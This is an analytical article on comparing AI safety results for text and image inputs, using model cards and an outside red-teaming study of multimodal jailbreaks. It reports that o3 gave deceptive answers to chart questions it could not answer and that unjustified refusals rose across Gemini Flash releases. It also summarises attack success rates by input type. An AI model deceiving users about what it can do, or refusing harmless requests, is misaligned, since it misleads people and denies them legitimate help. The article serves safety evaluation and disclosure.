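Comparing the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra cards can't show whether safety has improved faster with pictures than with text. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards directly. Even when a new card includes figures for an older model, they may come from a later version of that model.

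In another test described in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive responses to 87% of the questions, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it could not do a task. The questions were harmless, but the same difference in behavior would distort a count of refusals whenever the models could not read a harmful picture.

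### Gemini's results by input type

Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini list "text to text safety" and "image to text safety" separately but describe both in the same words, as automated evaluations that measure the company's safety policies. The description does not specify whether the harm in the image test comes from the picture, the typed words or only the combination of the two.

Each result is the change from an earlier model, in percentage points. An increase is worse on the safety tests and better on tone, which is measured separately, although the cards describe the figures as increases or decreases "in performance". The cards for Flash, a cheaper line of Gemini models, have "Lower is better" next to each safety result, presumably because the tests count policy violations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lacks that label but marks the two positive safety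 changes "non-egregious", which makes sense only if they are regressions.

The table combines the 3.1 Pro results with those in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.6 Flash card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Compared with | Text safety | Image safety | Multilingual safety | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 | +0.11 | −0.08 |
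| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | 0 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | 0 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | 0.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

(Changes in percentage points. In all four columns of figures, a minus sign is an improvement.)

None of these figures is a gap between text and images. Let T be the share of text prompts on which a model breaks the policies, and I the share of image prompts. The cards give only the changes, ΔT and ΔI. The difference between images and text in the new model is

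I(new) − T(new) = [I(old) − T(old)] + [ΔI − ΔT]

The model card for Gemini 3.6 Flash reports that text results improved by 1.35 points while image results did not change. Image results therefore either fell 1.35 points further behind text or lost that much of a lead. The card doesn't give the earlier difference between the two, so a reader can't calculate the current one.

A large gap could easily persist without showing up in such figures. Google DeepMind could still have reported no change on images even if later models had inherited the full 22.1-point gap that *MMAligner* found in Gemini-3-Flash. The calculation is also only a rough guide, because the cards do not describe the text and image prompts as pairs.

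The changes in text results from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash add up to an improvement of 0.58 points, but this total is unreliable because Google DeepMind revises its evaluations and prompts between model cards and warns that results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

The image result did not change in three successive Flash releases, while the text result changed by more than a point in two of them. The changes in text safety may not have carried over to images, as expected under the training view if only the safety training for text had changed. Alternatively, the image test may have been so easy that violations were already close to zero, or it may have had too few prompts to detect a change. The cards omit the violation rates and the number of prompts, which would help distinguish these explanations.

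Unjustified refusals rose in all three Flash releases. Google DeepMind measures these with borderline prompts that a model should answer, but does not report the results separately for each input type. Some of the stability on images could therefore come from the models refusing more harmless requests that include images.

The multilingual results changed more than the image results. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, violations fell by 0.4 points on the main text test and rose by 5.4 points on the multilingual one. The multilingual prompts were probably typed. If so, an attached encoder could not explain the difference, but uneven safety training across languages could, as with GPT-4 and Base64.

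Errors in the automated scoring may account for some of the smaller changes. Google DeepMind's staff reviewed content flagged by the tests and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". This review would not uncover harmful replies that the automated judge had passed. Separate teams also tried to provoke harmful output by hand, but the Flash model cards report only "similar or improved" safety for these tests and do not separate the results by input type.

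### Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon

An older release, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may have changed much more. Press reports in 2025 put its regressions at 4.1% on text safety and 9.6% on image safety. Google's technical report on the whole family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the safety results as "robust" and emphasises large gains in helpfulness and tone.

If the press figures are percentage-point changes like those in the later cards, image safety worsened by 5.5 points more than text safety. No release in the table has a gap close to that size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025) calls the model natively multimodal, so the regression would be a reason not to assume that joint training makes text and image safety change by similar amounts. It would not identify the cause. For example, Google might have trained the model to refuse less often in general, which could have affected image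 prompts more if refusals of those prompts were weaker to begin with.

Google has since published more about severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, runs to more than 90 pages, about 80 of which cover subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These assessments examine dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards. A model could do well on both and still respond differently to an everyday harmful request depending on whether it is typed or shown in an image.

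The Argon report is far longer than the first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a six-page model card that Google published after the model's release. Google had released the model without publishing its safety evaluations, and critics saw this as a breach of earlier promises. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the card's safety information "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report.

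### What the cards reveal about design and training

The model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash refers to the 3.7 Flash card for the model's architecture. The 3.7 Flash card refers to the 3.6 Flash card, which refers to the 3.5 Flash card. The 3.1 Pro card refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which does not mention encoders.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that generates video, is similarly brief. It describes the model as a transformer with "native multimodal support" for text, vision, video and audio. Like "natively multimodal", that phrase could describe a model with or without a separate encoder.

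Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) gives a little more detail about training after pretraining. The data included multimodal instructions paired with responses, along with human preferences and examples of tool use. For the training view, the important figure is how many of these training examples involved harmful pictures.

In the data and training section of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions diverse datasets, the filtering of personal information and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but doesn't describe the architecture. OpenAI also credits new safety training with making the model more resistant to jailbreaks. The model's better results on images could come from that training, from safety examples that include images, or from a better understanding of what images show.

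Google's references suggest that Gemini 3.5 Flash and the three models that followed it have much the same architecture. If so, the Flash releases resemble an experiment that changes the training while keeping the architecture fixed. A clear change in image safety between two releases would have supported the training view, but the reported change was zero each time.

### Eight releases tested from outside

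In a study published in 2026, outside researchers tried to make the comparison that the cards do not allow. They gave the same prompts to two generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who specialise in provoking harmful output, had written 363 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a text-only version and a version with an image, both using the same attack strategy, such as role play or an order not to refuse.

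In 211 image-text pairs, a harmless image accompanied harmful text. In 89, the image contained the harmful words, and in 63, a harmful image came with harmless or ambiguous text. Human annotators, who did not know which model had written a reply, rated its harm from 1 to 5. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply was harmful to any degree.

| Model | Attack success, text only, % | Attack success, with image, % | Difference, points |
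|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 9 | −21 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 27 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12 | 5 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63 | 61 | −2 |
| Pixtral Large | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31 | 47 | +16 |
| Qwen Omni | 33 | 35 | +2 |

Images made attacks much less successful on GPT-4o and much more successful on Qwen VL Plus. In the next generation, both differences almost disappeared. Among the Pixtral models, the difference was small in the 12B but larger in the Large, where the success rate was 10 points higher with images. With 363 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 5 points if one pair in five has a different outcome in the two forms, so the differences of 1 or 2 points are consistent with no real difference.

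Some figures in the paper's main text differ from those in its appendix. For GPT-4o, the main text reports attack success rates of 4.3% on text and 6.7% with images, while the appendix shows a higher rate on text. The table above uses the appendix figures, which fit the annotators' ratings better. Annotators judged 19.2% of GPT-4o's replies harmful to some degree, which is close to the average of the two appendix rates and far above either rate in the main text. The researchers also write that text attacks were more effective against every first-generation model, but their appendix shows the opposite for Qwen VL Plus.

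Most of the pairs did little to test whether a model recognizes harmful content in images. In 58% of them, both versions contained the harmful words as text and the image was harmless, so a model could respond safely by attending to the text alone. A model that missed harmful content in images might still do almost equally well on the two versions overall. The two versions were also not always equivalent. In one pair, which asks for a pop star's home address, the typed version gives her name and the other shows her photograph. A model that declines to identify people from photographs would look safer with the image for a reason that has little to do with the harm.

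The refusal counts support OpenAI's account of its change in training. Annotators marked 62.8% of GPT-4o's replies and 0.4% of GPT-5's as generic refusals. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o refused 83.4% of prompts with images and 39.7% of those without, a refusal gap of about −44 points. The gap for GPT-5 must be close to zero, because it hardly ever gave a generic refusal to either kind of prompt. The rate of harmful answers is therefore the better measure for GPT-5. *UniSAFE*, which compared typed instructions with images of the same words, likewise found almost equal rates for GPT-5.

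The overall rate can also mislead. Attack success, averaged over both forms, rose by 8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but more than half of GPT-5's harmful ratings were for mild harm. The share of replies rated very or extremely harmful fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. The researchers used 17 annotators for the first generation and 12 for the second, and a somewhat stricter second group could have caused part of the rise in mild ratings. That would affect the comparison between generations more than the comparison between text and images within one model.

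Annotators marked only 12.9% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's replies and 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's as generic refusals, which does not fit the researchers' explanation that Anthropic's Claude models received low harm ratings because they refused often. Most of the other replies counted as harmless engagement. Some may have been longer or more specific refusals, since the generic category covers only stock replies such as "I can't help with that". Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as safe with images as without them on these prompts.

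Tests that use disguised requests can also miss an effect that appears with plain ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image halved Pixtral-12B's refusals of plain harmful requests, but with disguised requests the model was equally unsafe in both forms. It gave generic refusals in only 2.1% of its replies to these attacks, so an image could hardly reduce them further.

The direction of the difference changed between generations of the same model family, so a single release is a poor guide to a developer's other models. The researchers could not explain the changes because they used the companies' public interfaces, which did not show the training data, the safety training or any extra moderation. OpenAI runs its main safety evaluations without that extra moderation, so its results and outside results may describe different systems even when the model has the same name.

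### What developers could publish

A more useful card would need a few additional figures. Each would answer a different question about the gap:

| Disclosure | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Rates of refusal and harmful answers on paired prompts, with the number of pairs | Does the model have a gap, and how large is it? |
| Refusals of harmless requests in each form | Is the model safe with pictures only because it refuses too much? |
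| Accuracy in reading the test images and recordings | Did the model understand the harmful request? |
| Number of safety examples by input type and kind of harm | Does the gap follow the coverage of safety training? |
| When each input entered training, and whether an encoder stayed frozen | Does the gap follow the design? |
| Typed refusals compared with those of a text-only model that had the same safety training | Did joint training weaken refusals? |

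The paired test would need only about 960 pairs to measure a small gap to within 2 percentage points, if 10% of pairs had different outcomes in the two forms. The developer would need separate results for images of written words, images of harmful scenes, and harmless images beside harmful text, because the earlier experiments found very different effects for each and a single average could hide a large gap in one of them.

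OpenAI reported GPT-4o's scores for typed and spoken input, and Google DeepMind described the encoders in Gemma 4, but no known model card gives both kinds of information for the same model.

Tests during training would provide the most informative disclosure. A developer could run the paired prompts after safety training on text alone, then train the model on safety examples with pictures and run the prompts again. In a natively multimodal model without an encoder, the first run would test the prediction on which the attachment and training views differ most. The developer could publish the results without releasing the model or its training data.

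Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. The exact training data mixture is commercially valuable, and a detailed list of weak spots could help attackers. Overall failure rates for broad categories would reveal much less, since anyone with access to the model can estimate them by running prompts. Even an approximate range for the training data would help. If a developer disclosed that 10% to 20% of its safety examples contained an image and almost none contained speech, outsiders could test whether the model's safety gaps followed the same pattern.
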